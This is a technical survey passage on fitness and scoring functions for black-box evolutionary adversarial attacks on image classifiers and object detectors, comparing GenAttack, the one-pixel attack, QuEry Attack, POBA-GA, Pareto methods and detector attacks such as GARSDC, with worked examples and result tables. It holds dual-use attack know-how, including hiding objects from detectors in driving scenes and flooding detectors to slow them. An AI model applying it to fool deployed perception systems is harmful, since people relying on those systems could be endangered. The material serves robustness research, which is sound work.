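In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. Each image had a random target class and a limit of 100,000 queries, and the L-infinity budgets were 0.30 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. GenAttack reached the target on 100% of the MNIST images, with a median of 996 queries per successful attack, and on 96.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, with a median of 804. ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates gradients, succeeded on 98% and 93.3%, with medians of 2,118,222 and 2,064,798 queries.

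The fitness function can't be credited with a more than two-thousandfold gap in queries, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. ZOO estimates slopes one input value at a time, and its objective also penalises the length of the perturbation, while GenAttack only has to keep the perturbation within a fixed limit. Much of the gap reflects ZOO's inefficiency, since two other gradient-estimation attacks from the same period needed only 18% and 33% more queries than GenAttack on ImageNet.

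Alzantot and colleagues call the target-class probability a reasonable choice of score, but say they found it "more efficient" to also reward a decrease in the other classes' probabilities. They tested different population sizes and mutation rates but report no experiment that compares fitness functions. Their explanation can't be right as stated, because raising the target's probability already lowers the total of the others. The two scores would give the same search under rank-based selection.

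The claim may still be true of GenAttack, for a different reason. If a mutation raises the target's logit by 0.1 and leaves the other logits alone, the log-odds rise by exactly 0.1 from any starting point, and at T = 0.1 the candidate's selection weight grows by a factor of 2.7. If the fitness is instead the plain probability and the target starts at 0.0001, the same mutation raises it to only 0.00011, and the weight grows by a factor of 1.0001. Softmax selection on the plain probability would therefore be close to random early in a targeted attack, when the target's probability is tiny.

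The benefit comes from the logarithm, which Alzantot and colleagues mention only as a way to reduce numerical instability. The sum over the other classes adds almost nothing at this stage, since log(1 − p(t)) is close to zero when p(t) is small, so the rows for log-odds and log p(t) at T = 0.1 are nearly identical. Lowering the temperature could also sharpen selection on the plain probability, but no single temperature would suit the whole run. A temperature low enough to separate 0.0001 from 0.00011 would make selection extremely greedy once the probabilities reached 0.1.

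### Replacing values with ranks

An attacker can also deliberately discard the size of score differences. *Fitness shaping* replaces each raw score with a number that usually depends only on rank. The technique is standard in NES, where the scores weight the sampled perturbations in the gradient estimate. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) explains that when scores fluctuate wildly, a few extreme values distort the estimate, and the search may converge too early or become numerically unstable. Its shaping function gives no weight to the worse half of the population and steadily rising weight to the better half.

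*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) gives two common formulas. One is rank/N − 0.5, where N is the population size and the best candidate has rank N. The other, standardisation, subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation. Both keep the size of the update under control, but only the rank formula makes the search independent of monotone changes. Take an untargeted attack that maximises cross-entropy, with four candidates:

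| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | −0.62 | −0.58 | −0.54 | 1.73 |
| Rank/N − 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Standardisation leaves the outlier dominant and the other three nearly tied. Ranks separate those three but discard how far ahead the best candidate is. Losing that information helps if the lead is a fluke, but hurts if it reflects a real weak spot in the network. The exact shape of the rank weights seems to matter less. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) reports finding that the choice was not crucial, as long as the weights followed the ranks.

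Rank shaping needs at least two candidates to compare. Qiu and colleagues ran NES with a population of one, so we can't tell from their results how well NES would do with rank shaping.

Even a purely rank-based attack becomes sensitive to the scale of a score once the attacker adds a second term to it. Suppose an untargeted attack minimises p(y) plus 0.1 times the size of the perturbation. A candidate with p(y) = 0.04 and size 2 scores 0.24 and beats one with p(y) = 0.02 and size 3, which scores 0.32. If the attacker replaces p(y) with log p(y), the scores become −3.02 and −3.61, and the larger perturbation wins.

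## How should the size of the perturbation enter the score?

An adversarial perturbation should change the label and be small. These aims conflict because larger perturbations usually lower the margin further. Attackers handle this in four main ways. Below, m is the margin and s is the perturbation's size as a fraction of the maximum allowed. Lower is better for both.

- With a *hard budget*, the attacker minimises m and never lets s exceed 1.
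- With a *weighted sum*, the attacker minimises m + w·s, where w is the penalty weight.
- With a *two-stage score*, the attacker minimises m until a candidate succeeds, and compares successful candidates by s.
- With *Pareto selection*, the attacker keeps m and s apart and prefers candidates that no other candidate beats on both.

The table applies all four to the same five candidates. D barely changes the image or the network's output, while G and H fool the network.

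| Candidate | m | s | Hard budget | Weighted sum, w = 2 | Two stages | Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.80 | 0.05 | 5th | 1st | 5th | 1 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.40 | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd | 1 |
| F | 0.35 | 0.60 | 4th | 5th | 4th | 2 |
| G | −0.10 | 0.80 | 2nd | 4th | 1st | 1 |
| H | −0.60 | 1.00 | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 1 |

An attacker who wants a small adversarial example would choose G, but only the two-stage score puts it first. The hard budget puts the larger H first, the weighted sum puts the harmless D first, and Pareto selection ranks D, E, G and H equally.

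### A hard budget

GenAttack and Square Attack both use a hard budget. For an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker clips every value of the perturbation:

δᵢ ← max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ))

For an L2 budget, the attacker can scale down the whole perturbation until its length is ε. An L0 budget can be built into the encoding, as in the one-pixel attack, where each candidate encodes a change to only one pixel. With a fixed budget, the attacker has no weight to tune, and the success rate is easy to interpret as the share of images on which the attack found an error within the budget.

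The success rate depends heavily on the budget. When Zarzecki and Arabas ran differential evolution on CIFAR-10 without any penalty, the attack succeeded on 2.6% of images with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, 28.6% with 0.1 and 59.7% with 0.2.

A hard budget is a poor fit when the attacker wants to find the smallest adversarial perturbation. Suppose that minimum is 0.01 for one image and 0.049 for another. With a budget of 0.05, the attack may return a perturbation of 0.05 for both, because the score doesn't reward smaller ones. The attacker can repeat the attack with different budgets, halving the range of possible minimum sizes each time. Five rounds narrow a range of 0.05 to about 0.0016, but this requires running five attacks instead of one, and a failed round may only mean that the search was too weak.

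### A weighted sum

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, extended their one-pixel attack to five pixels and added a penalty for the change in colour. They minimise

fitness = 0.25·p(y) + 0.75·C, with C = (R + G + B)/256

where R, G and B are the average changes to the red, green and blue values of a modified pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

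This score can rank a harmless change above a successful attack. Suppose an image's true class has a probability of 0.90. One candidate changes each colour value by a single level and doesn't affect the network's output. Its C is 3/256, or 0.012, and its fitness is 0.225 + 0.009 = 0.234. Another candidate changes each value by 40 levels and cuts the true class's probability to 0.05, enough to change the label. Its C is 0.469 and its fitness is 0.013 + 0.352 = 0.364. The harmless candidate ranks higher because its fitness is lower.

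An untouched image never scores above 0.25, because p(y) is at most 1. A candidate that changes the colours by more than about 28 levels on average therefore scores worse than the untouched image, even if it reduces p(y) to zero.

The sum can also discourage the first steps towards a successful attack. Suppose a network has two classes and its logit margin falls steadily from 4 to −4 as a perturbation grows to full strength, where C is 0.2.

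| Strength of perturbation | 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(y) | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 |
| 0.25·p(y) + 0.75·C | 0.246 | 0.258 | 0.200 | 0.142 | 0.155 |

The fitness gets worse before it gets better because the penalty grows immediately, while the probability changes little at first, on the flat part of its S-shaped curve. Selection would reject the candidate at 25% and miss the better ones beyond it unless a mutation jumped directly to one of them. The logit margin avoids this problem because it falls at a constant rate in the example. Every step improves the fitness as long as it lowers the margin by more than it raises the penalty.

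Su and colleagues say that a higher weight on p(y) drastically increased the colour changes, while a higher weight on C raised p(y), but by less. They conclude that a low p(y) is much easier to reach than a low C. They give no figures for other weights, so we can't tell how much the heavy penalty lowered the success rate. A penalty doesn't always lower it, since Zarzecki and Arabas found that a small weight raised the success rate of most of their algorithms.

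Su and colleagues tested 500 images on each of three CIFAR-10 networks and 250 ImageNet images on AlexNet, with the same population size and query limit as in the one-pixel attack. In the table, the scale factor sets how far differential evolution moves at each step, and the colour change is the average number of levels per channel.

| Network | Success, scale factor 0.1 | Colour change | Success, scale factor 0.5 | Colour change |
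|---|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 71.86% | 20.44 | 72.29% | 24.64 |
| Network in Network | 77.64% | 14.76 | 78.24% | 18.99 |
| VGG16 | 56.49% | 22.98 | 61.28% | 24.62 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 31.87% | 2.36 | 26.69% | 6.19 |

Smaller steps reduced the colour change on every network, and success fell little or not at all except on VGG16. The balance between perturbation size and success therefore depends on the search settings as well as on the weights.

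The penalty also made the stopping rule almost useless. The search was meant to stop early if a candidate's fitness fell below 0.007, but even if p(y) is zero, that requires an average colour change of less than one level per channel. Su and colleagues report that the runs used the full 40,000 evaluations on average.

### A penalty inside a budget

An attacker can combine a penalty with a hard budget. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, did so after noticing that most of their evolved examples lay at the edge of the budget. Their QuEry Attack clips candidates to an L-infinity budget and minimises

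fitness = z(y) − z(r) + λ·‖x̂ − x‖₂

where x is the original image, x̂ is the candidate and the penalty weight λ is 1.

The penalty has less influence on the final perturbation than this formula suggests. The search stops at the first success, so it never shrinks a successful candidate. The mutations also limit the penalty's effect. The first candidates contain stripes of plus or minus ε, and each mutation adds plus or minus 2ε to a square and clips the result, so almost every changed value ends up exactly at the edge of the budget. The penalty can therefore favour candidates with fewer changed values, but not candidates with smaller changes to each value.

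The effect of a fixed weight also depends on image size. If every value changes by 6/255, the L2 length is 1.3 for a CIFAR-10 image but 9.1 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With λ = 1, the penalty is therefore seven times as large for the larger image. Dividing the length by the square root of the number of values would remove this difference.

Lapid and colleagues attacked 200 images per network, with a limit of 84,000 queries on ImageNet and 42,000 on CIFAR-10. These are the results for their tightest budget, 6/255:

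| Network | QuEry Attack: success | Median queries | Square Attack: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 99.5% | 276 | 99.0% | 263 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 211 | 99.0% | 248 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 100% | 77 | 100% | 86 |
| Inception-v3, CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 428 | 95.5% | 776 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 565 | 87.0% | 449 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 741 | 88.5% | 890 |

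On ImageNet, QuEry Attack and Square Attack perform almost equally well, although Square Attack uses the margin without a penalty. With a perturbation budget of 24/255, QuEry Attack needed a median of one or two queries, so the random stripes usually succeeded before the score had any effect. Lapid and colleagues did not run QuEry Attack with λ = 0, so the results don't show whether the penalty helped.

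A gentler combination penalises only the part of the perturbation that exceeds a limit. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, use it to evolve a single pattern Δ that should fool a network on many images. They maximise

fitness = Γ − λ·max(0, ‖Δ‖ − ε)

where Γ measures how often the pattern causes an error. The limit ε shrinks from 85 to 35 during the run, so the search can begin with large perturbations and has to tighten them later. A candidate just outside the limit loses a little fitness instead of being thrown out, and selection can still favour the smaller of two oversized candidates.

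A moving limit does not guarantee that the final candidate falls within it. Over 64 generations, the length of the pattern fell from about 110 to about 40, which was still above the final limit. The moving limit also worked badly with the common practice of carrying the best candidate into the next generation unchanged, because a large perturbation from the first generation kept the top rank for the rest of the run. Wang and colleagues fixed this by dropping the practice and requiring every candidate to qualify again in each generation.

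Their pattern cut the accuracy of the network GoogLeNet from 69.8% to 40.6%. An earlier evolutionary attack had reached 44.6% after 1,408 generations, with a mean squared change about eight times as large. The newer attack also changed the encoding and the mutation schedule, so the improvement can't be credited to the soft limit alone.

### Two stages

A two-stage score avoids paying for smallness before there is a success to shrink. In POBA-GA, Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, maximise an attack term that is the probability margin with its sign reversed:

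P = p(r) − p(y)

The fitness of a candidate that has not fooled the network is simply P. For one that has, it is

fitness = P − α·Z/Z_max

where Z is the size of the perturbation, Z_max is the largest size in the generation that produced the first success, and α is 3.

The printed formula can rank failures above successes, which is a serious flaw. If sizes are shares of Z_max, the successful candidates G and H from the opening table score 0.10 − 2.40 = −2.30 and 0.60 − 3.00 = −2.40. The failures D, E and F receive no penalty and score −0.80, −0.30 and −0.35. All three outrank both successes, so a search that keeps the fittest candidates could discard the successes. Adding α to the fitness of every success would fix this. G would then score 0.70 and H 0.60, above any failure.

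Chen and colleagues' parent selection has the same problem with negative scores as GenAttack's printed crossover rule. It gives each candidate a chance equal to its fitness divided by the population's total fitness. Before the first success, if two candidates score −0.1 and −0.3, the worse one therefore becomes a parent 75% of the time. Survivor selection still favors better candidates at this stage, because it keeps the best of the parents and children combined. The released results are hard to reconcile with the printed formulas, so the actual program may well differ.

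The attack reached 100% success on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On three ImageNet networks it did as follows.

| Network | Success | Queries to first success | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 96% | 536 | 3,786 |
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 492 | 3,614 |
| Inception-v3 | 95% | 471 | 3,573 |

About 86% of the queries were used to shrink perturbations that already worked. Raising the weight α to 10 and the number of queries to 54,000 reduced the per-pixel L2 measure from about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in the main experiment to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, without any loss of success. Chen and colleagues credit the high success rate mainly to ignoring size at first. That is plausible, but they did not test the attack without the switch, and they also kept the initial perturbations small.

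One size measure, Z, passes each pixel's change through an S-shaped curve. With the settings used in the attacks, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.135, 0.2 as 0.453, 0.4 as 0.905 and 0.6 as 0.950. On VGG19, attacks that penalised Z ended with an L2 measure 25% lower than attacks that penalised L2 itself, with the same number of queries and the same 96% success rate.

Penalising L2 reduces it less effectively than penalising Z does. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Z magnifying the differences between perturbations, which strengthens selection between them. If so, Z acts partly like a larger penalty weight, and raising α for the L2 version might have made it equally effective.

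### Separate objectives

Pareto selection needs no penalty weight. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. *Non-dominated sorting* ranks candidates by this relation. Front 1 contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. The attacker sets these aside and repeats the procedure on the rest to get front 2, and so on. In the opening table, E has a lower margin and a smaller size than F, so F is in front 2.

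The best-known algorithm of this kind is NSGA-II. It uses a *crowding distance* to keep the candidates on a front spread out, but it can't guarantee that it has found the best possible trade-offs (*Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*, 2025).

Pareto selection can keep candidates that a weighted sum would never rank first. Suppose the untouched image has m = 1 and s = 0, a halfway candidate has m = 0.6 and s = 0.5, and a large perturbation has m = 0 and s = 1. The halfway candidate has a lower m + w·s than the untouched image only if w is below 0.8, and a lower one than the large perturbation only if w is above 1.2. No weight satisfies both conditions. Wang and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of weighted sums. It matters in an attack because the search may reach a successful perturbation through the halfway candidate.

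A rank-based algorithm can use the fronts directly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) sorts 50 candidates into fronts and updates CMA-ES using the best 30%. For adversarial attacks, it orders candidates on the same front randomly, to try to stop the search from settling too early on one type of attack.

Pareto selection, however, protects useless candidates. No candidate can dominate an unmodified image, because none has a smaller perturbation. Barely changed images can therefore stay in the population throughout the search, although the attacker would never accept them as final results.

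Williams and Li, in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, published in 2023, changed the rule of domination to prevent this. Their attack modifies at most 24 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image or 150 of an ImageNet image, and sets each colour change to −1, 0 or 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They compare two candidates as follows:

1. A success dominates a failure.
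2. Between two successes, the one with the smaller L2 length dominates.
3. Between two failures, the one with the lower loss dominates.

The loss is the logit margin in untargeted attacks and cross-entropy on the target class in targeted ones. These rules rank any two candidates unless they tie, so there are no trade-offs to sort into Pareto fronts. The resulting score has two stages and no weight, and it avoids the flaw in POBA-GA's printed formula.

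Williams and Li compared their rule with ordinary Pareto domination, keeping everything else the same, on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. Each attack had 1,000 queries.

| Attack and rule | Success | Pixels changed | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, success first | 44.2% | 18.4 | 11.9 |
| Targeted, ordinary domination | 8.6% | 23.5 | 21.1 |
| Untargeted, success first | 84.4% | 15.0 | 8.0 |
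| Untargeted, ordinary domination | 82.5% | 19.6 | 8.1 |

(The caption of the published table swaps the targeted and untargeted results, but the accompanying text and a second table support this reading.)

The modified rule greatly increased the success rate of targeted attacks but made little difference to that of untargeted ones. On a conventionally trained network, with and without a defence that adds random noise, it succeeded in 83% to 87% of targeted attacks, compared with 8% to 9% for ordinary domination. In untargeted attacks on two robust ImageNet networks, both rules succeeded about 99% of the time, but the modified rule cut the L2 length of the perturbations by about a third. Targeted attacks probably benefited more because they need many small improvements in the loss, and ordinary domination doesn't reliably keep the candidate that has improved the most.

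However, the experiment is a harsh test of Pareto selection because the population had only two members. Two candidates can hardly represent a range of trade-offs, and if one is a nearly untouched image, half the population is wasted. Pareto selection might work better with a larger population.

Williams and Li also tested their rule for comparing candidates in Sparse-RS, a random search. With the rule, Sparse-RS matched their own attack's 44.2% success rate in targeted attacks and came within a percentage point of its rate in untargeted ones, though with larger perturbations. The comparison rule therefore affected success more than the choice between these two search methods.

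There is little other evidence on Pareto selection. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of a hard limit with Pareto selection for universal perturbations, but they say in one place that the limit worked better and in another that Pareto selection did.

A Pareto search also produces a set of candidates, so the attacker still has to choose one. *OASIS* (2026), which attacks text classifiers, uses NSGA-II to balance success against the size of the change, then applies a separate rule to select a compromise. For a single image, the choice is easy because the attacker can take the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The other candidates are useful mainly for breeding new ones or for showing how quickly the margin shrinks as the perturbation grows.

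### Do norms measure what people notice?

All these methods depend on a measure of size, and the usual norms can be identical for perturbations that look quite different. Brightening every pixel of a mid-grey image by 0.1 makes the picture slightly lighter. Brightening a random half of the pixels by 0.1 and darkening the other half by 0.1 makes it grainy. Both changes have the same L0, L2 and L-infinity norms.

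*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) asked people to judge when a changed image became just noticeably different, and compared their answers with several measures. None of the pixel norms matched the answers, and neither did earth mover's distance (the effort needed to rearrange one image's brightness into the other's), structural similarity (which compares local patterns) or distances inside a neural network. The 3-norm, the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes, came closest, but its value still varied considerably among changes that people found equally noticeable.

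A perturbation's norm still has some bearing on whether people notice it. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) asked online workers whether photographs of faces had been digitally altered. For an attack using natural evolution strategies, the workers' majority verdict was right 47% of the time with a perturbation budget of 10 and 68% of the time with a budget of 25, although accuracy did not rise at every step in between. The larger budget also made the attack easier to carry out, raising its success rate from 76% to 100% and reducing its average number of queries from 5,287 to 1,765.

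How much the mismatch matters depends on the purpose of the attack. If the attack tests robustness to L2 changes, L2 is the right measure by definition, even where it differs from what people see. If the goal is a change that nobody notices, a low norm is only indirect evidence of success. Chen and colleagues intended POBA-GA's Z to match human vision more closely, but their evidence that it does is a comparison of nine pictures, not a survey of viewers.

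Human judgement can also replace the norm. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), CMA-ES generates 20 candidates at a time and a person picks the five that look closest to the original. To test whether such choices are consistent, the study showed 20 participants sets of up to 20 adversarial images made from traffic signs and CIFAR-10 pictures. The participants largely agreed with one another, but their rankings differed from the ranking by L1, the sum of all the absolute changes. Human judgement can therefore serve as a fairly stable score, but it is slow because someone has to look at every generation. The searches that produced these test images ran for only three generations.

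## How is a candidate scored against an object detector?

An object detector returns a list of boxes whose length can change from one candidate to the next, whereas a classifier returns the same number of probabilities for every image. The attacker therefore has to decide which boxes to include before reducing them to one number.

### What a detector returns

*ObjectSeeker* (2022), a paper on protecting detectors, represents a detection as four box coordinates, a class label, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Two filters then remove boxes before the attacker sees the output. The first drops every box whose confidence is below the *confidence threshold*. The second, *non-maximum suppression*, removes duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the next remaining box. With score access, the attacker sees the confidences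 of the boxes that remain. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) assumes this kind of access for an attack that updates a patch with NES and enlarges it when progress stalls.

The usual measure of overlap between two boxes is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

IoU = area the boxes share / total area they cover

IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Sliding a box sideways by a third of its width gives it an IoU of 0.5 with its old position. A detection is correct if its label is right and its IoU with the true box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Any other box is a *false detection*, and an object without a correct box is a *missed detection*.

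Non-maximum suppression can hide an attack's progress. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, point out that when an attack removes the best box on an object, a slightly worse one often takes its place. Suppose a detector finds a car twice, with confidences of 0.81 and 0.78, and suppresses the weaker box. If a candidate cuts the stronger box to 0.40, the detector reports the other one instead. The attacker sees the car's confidence fall by only 0.03, although the originally stronger box has lost about half its confidence. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, note that detectors of the DETR family, which use the transformer architecture, don't use non-maximum suppression.

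### Three candidates and eight scores

Suppose a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 finds three objects in the original image, with confidences of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.60. The attacker wants to hide them all. Candidate A lowers the confidences to 0.70, 0.66 and 0.52. Candidate B leaves the first two unchanged but removes the third box. Candidate C produces four boxes at 0.51, of which three cover the original objects and one is false. No original box has moved.

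| Score | Attacker wants it | Original | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of boxes | low | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | B |
| Summed confidence | low | 2.33 | 1.88 | 1.73 | 2.04 | B |
| Mean over returned boxes | low | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.51 | C |
| Mean over original objects | low | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.51 | C |
| Maximum confidence | low | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.51 | C |
| Mean overlap with original boxes | low | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | B |
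| Missed detections | high | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| False detections | high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |

A scores no better than the original image by box count, although it has weakened every detection. The count changes only when a box crosses the threshold, so a search that relies on it faces large plateaus. If the image contains a single object, the count can only fall from 1 to 0, which makes it a yes-or-no score.

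Summed confidence rewards A but still ranks B first, because a box's contribution drops from at least 0.5 to zero when the box disappears. B gains 0.60 from the third object even if that object's confidence has only fallen to 0.49. A gains only 0.45, the total amount by which it lowered the three confidences. An attacker who wants an empty list may well do better with A, since B hasn't weakened the two strongest detections. Summing only the part of each confidence above the threshold would remove the jump. The original image would then score 0.83, A 0.38, B 0.73 and C 0.04.

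The sum can also penalise harmless extra boxes. Suppose a candidate hides the third object but creates a false box on an empty stretch of road, with a confidence of 0.65. Its sum is 2.38, which is worse than the original's 2.33, even though it has hidden an object. To avoid this, the attacker can count only the boxes that match an original object by class and overlap.

A mean over the returned boxes has a different flaw. B's mean is 0.87, worse than the original's 0.78, because the weakest box is no longer in the average. Dividing by the number of original objects fixes this. TM-EVO, a genetic attack described by McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues in *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (2024), uses this method. The paper describes TM-EVO's predecessor, EvoAttack (Chan and Cheng, *Evoattack*, 2025), as using an aggregate of the detected objects'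 confidences.

Like a classifier's margin, maximum confidence shows whether the attack has succeeded, because the list of detections is empty exactly when the maximum is below the threshold. During the search, though, it reflects only the strongest detection. If a candidate lowers the 0.81 and 0.60 boxes to 0.55 but leaves the 0.92 box unchanged, the maximum stays at 0.92. If another candidate lowers only the 0.92 box, to 0.50, the maximum falls only to 0.81, the confidence of the next-strongest detection.

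None of these scores can use a box below the threshold. B gets the same score whether its third object has a confidence of 0.49, and could reappear after a tiny change to the image, or 0.01. When an attacker tries to create a false box, the box's confidence can likewise climb from 0.01 to 0.49 without changing the score. If the service lets users choose the threshold, the attacker can search with a low one and judge success with a higher one.

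The threshold affects the reported results too. TM-EVO counts an attack as successful when no object has a confidence above 0.9. A and C both succeed by that standard, but at a threshold of 0.5 neither hides a single object. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) plots the success rate across the whole range of thresholds instead of choosing one.

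### Overlap with the original boxes

An attacker who sees boxes and labels but no confidences can still compute a graded score from the positions of the boxes. Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, take each box from the original image, find the new box of the same class that overlaps it most, and average these IoU values:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ max IoU(original box i, new box of the same class)

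The score is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if every object disappears or changes its label. A box that shifts or shrinks gives a value in between, so the score can show progress before any object disappears. Candidate A scores 1, like the untouched image, because it lowered the detector's confidence in the boxes without moving them.

The formula also allows one new box to match two old ones. If two pedestrians stand close together and their boxes have an IoU of 0.4, hiding one of them lowers the score to (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 instead of 0.5. The formula also ignores false boxes. Doan and colleagues list "ghost objects" among the errors they want to cause, and their attack produced some, but a ghost elsewhere in the image doesn't improve a candidate's overlap score.

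Doan and colleagues search with NSGA-II, using three separate objectives: low overlap, a small L2 norm, and a large distance between the perturbation and the objects. The search runs for 100 generations with a population of 101 candidates, one of which starts as the unmodified image. They trained 25 copies each of DETR and of YOLOv5, a fast detector built from convolutional layers, and attacked each on 16 driving scenes. They allowed changes only to the right half of the image and looked for errors on the left. DETR's overlap score fell further than YOLOv5's, and with smaller perturbations. The comparison shows only the best candidate for each objective from every run, so readers can learn little from it about the trade-offs in between.

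### When a count is enough

When the detector doesn't return confidence scores, it can be sensible to score a candidate by counting missed detections, false detections or both, depending on the attacker's goal. If the image contains many objects, the count at least separates candidates that hide one object from those that hide five, but if it contains only one, the attacker needs another source of guidance.

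Navaratnarajah and colleagues get that guidance by finding which pixels matter before the attack begins. Their method, BlackCAtt, isn't evolutionary. It masks parts of the image to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the detection, adds noise to some of those pixels, and checks whether the detection box disappears. They tested it on photographs with exactly one detection. With a limit on how different the image could look, three versions of the method hid the object from a YOLO detector in 28% to 33% of cases, compared with 10% for noise around the edges of the box. Finding the pixels without seeing the detector's confidences takes about 2,125 extra queries per image.

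In the same study, success depended strongly on the goal. With confidences available and the same L2 limit for all goals, Square Attack added a false detection in 79.2% of cases, removed the detection in 27.7% and changed its label in 5.4%. If the fitness function rewards any kind of error, the search may find only the easy ones, so a single success rate for "attacks on a detector" can be misleading.

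A count also suits an attacker who wants to flood the output with boxes. Extra boxes slow the detector down because non-maximum suppression takes longer when it has more boxes to compare, as *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) explains. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) adds false objects for this purpose while preserving the original detections, so that the attack goes unnoticed for longer. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (2024) pursues the same aim without access to the network's internals. It assumes that running time is proportional to the number of objects and tries to increase that number.

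Summed confidence can be a misleading score for a flooding attack. Ten false boxes at 0.9 sum to 9.0 and seventeen at 0.51 sum to 8.67, but the seventeen probably take the detector longer to process. A count of the returned boxes changes only in whole steps, which is less of a problem here because an image can gain hundreds of boxes and each new one improves the score. The count is still only a proxy for the delay, which depends on how many boxes enter non-maximum suppression rather than how many survive it. An attacker who can time the responses could use the delay itself as the score.

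*Steal Now and Attack Later* builds its images from components collected in advance instead of evolving them. Few evolutionary attacks seem to use the number of detected boxes alone as their fitness, probably because most aim to hide objects and have access to the detector's confidence scores.

### Hiding real objects while adding false ones

Liang and colleagues wanted to reduce correct detections and increase false ones. They argue that when a correct box is lost, false boxes can keep another box from replacing it as the correct detection. This is plausible because non-maximum suppression can delete a better-placed box when a misplaced neighbour has higher confidence.

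Their fitness uses a margin m for each box, with the box's current class in place of the true class. With equal weights, the quantity to minimise is

F = 0.5·Σ m(correct boxes) − 0.5·Σ m(false boxes)

If a correct box on a car has a margin of 0.65 and a false box labelled "person" has a margin of 0.25, F is 0.325 − 0.125 = 0.20. Adding a second false box with a margin of 0.30 would reduce F to 0.05. Halving the car's margin instead would reduce it to about 0.04, so the two kinds of progress lower F by nearly the same amount in this case.

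This score requires the probabilities of several classes for each box, which is more than many services return. It also depends on how the attack sorts the boxes. If it sorts them again for each candidate, a change of label causes no jump, because the margin is zero when the label changes, but a change of position does. If a box with a margin of 0.6 slides from an IoU of 0.51 with the true object to 0.49, it moves from one sum to the other and F drops by 0.6 at once.

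Liang and colleagues' fitness function, F, is a weighted sum, so selection acts on a single number, although they present the attack as multi-objective and discuss Pareto fronts. They also say in one place that F should be minimised and in another that selection favours greater fitness, so anyone who reimplements the attack has to reverse a sign.

The attack, GARSDC, is a genetic algorithm with a population of two. It starts with perturbations computed by gradient attacks on Faster R-CNN and SSD, two detectors whose weights the attacker has. Perturbations often transfer between detectors, and the different designs of these two networks keep the pair diverse. The search then modifies small random patches, split into four parts, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 4,000 queries per image.

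The experiments used part of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The measure is *mean average precision* (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. A strong attack lowers mAP. The main comparison is with *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (PRFA, 2022), which uses random search to change rectangles in the image.

| Detector | mAP, no attack | mAP, PRFA | mAP, GARSDC | Queries, PRFA | Queries, GARSDC |
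|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 3,500 | 1,837 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3,395 | 3,106 |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 3,570 | 1,838 |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 3,697 | 2,817 |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 3,220 | 2,691 |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 3,925 | 2,938 |

On average, GARSDC left the mAP about 0.12 lower than PRFA did and used about 1,000 fewer queries. The abstract's phrase "by about 1000 times" refers to this difference of 1,000 queries, not a factor of 1,000. The query counts don't include the work of computing the starting perturbations.

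Liang and colleagues also changed the parts of the attack separately on two detectors, which gives a rare direct test of a detector score.

| Version | mAP, GFL | mAP, YOLOX |
|---|---|---|
| PRFA | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| PRFA with the combined score | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| PRFA with one transferred perturbation as its start | 0.21 | 0.31 |
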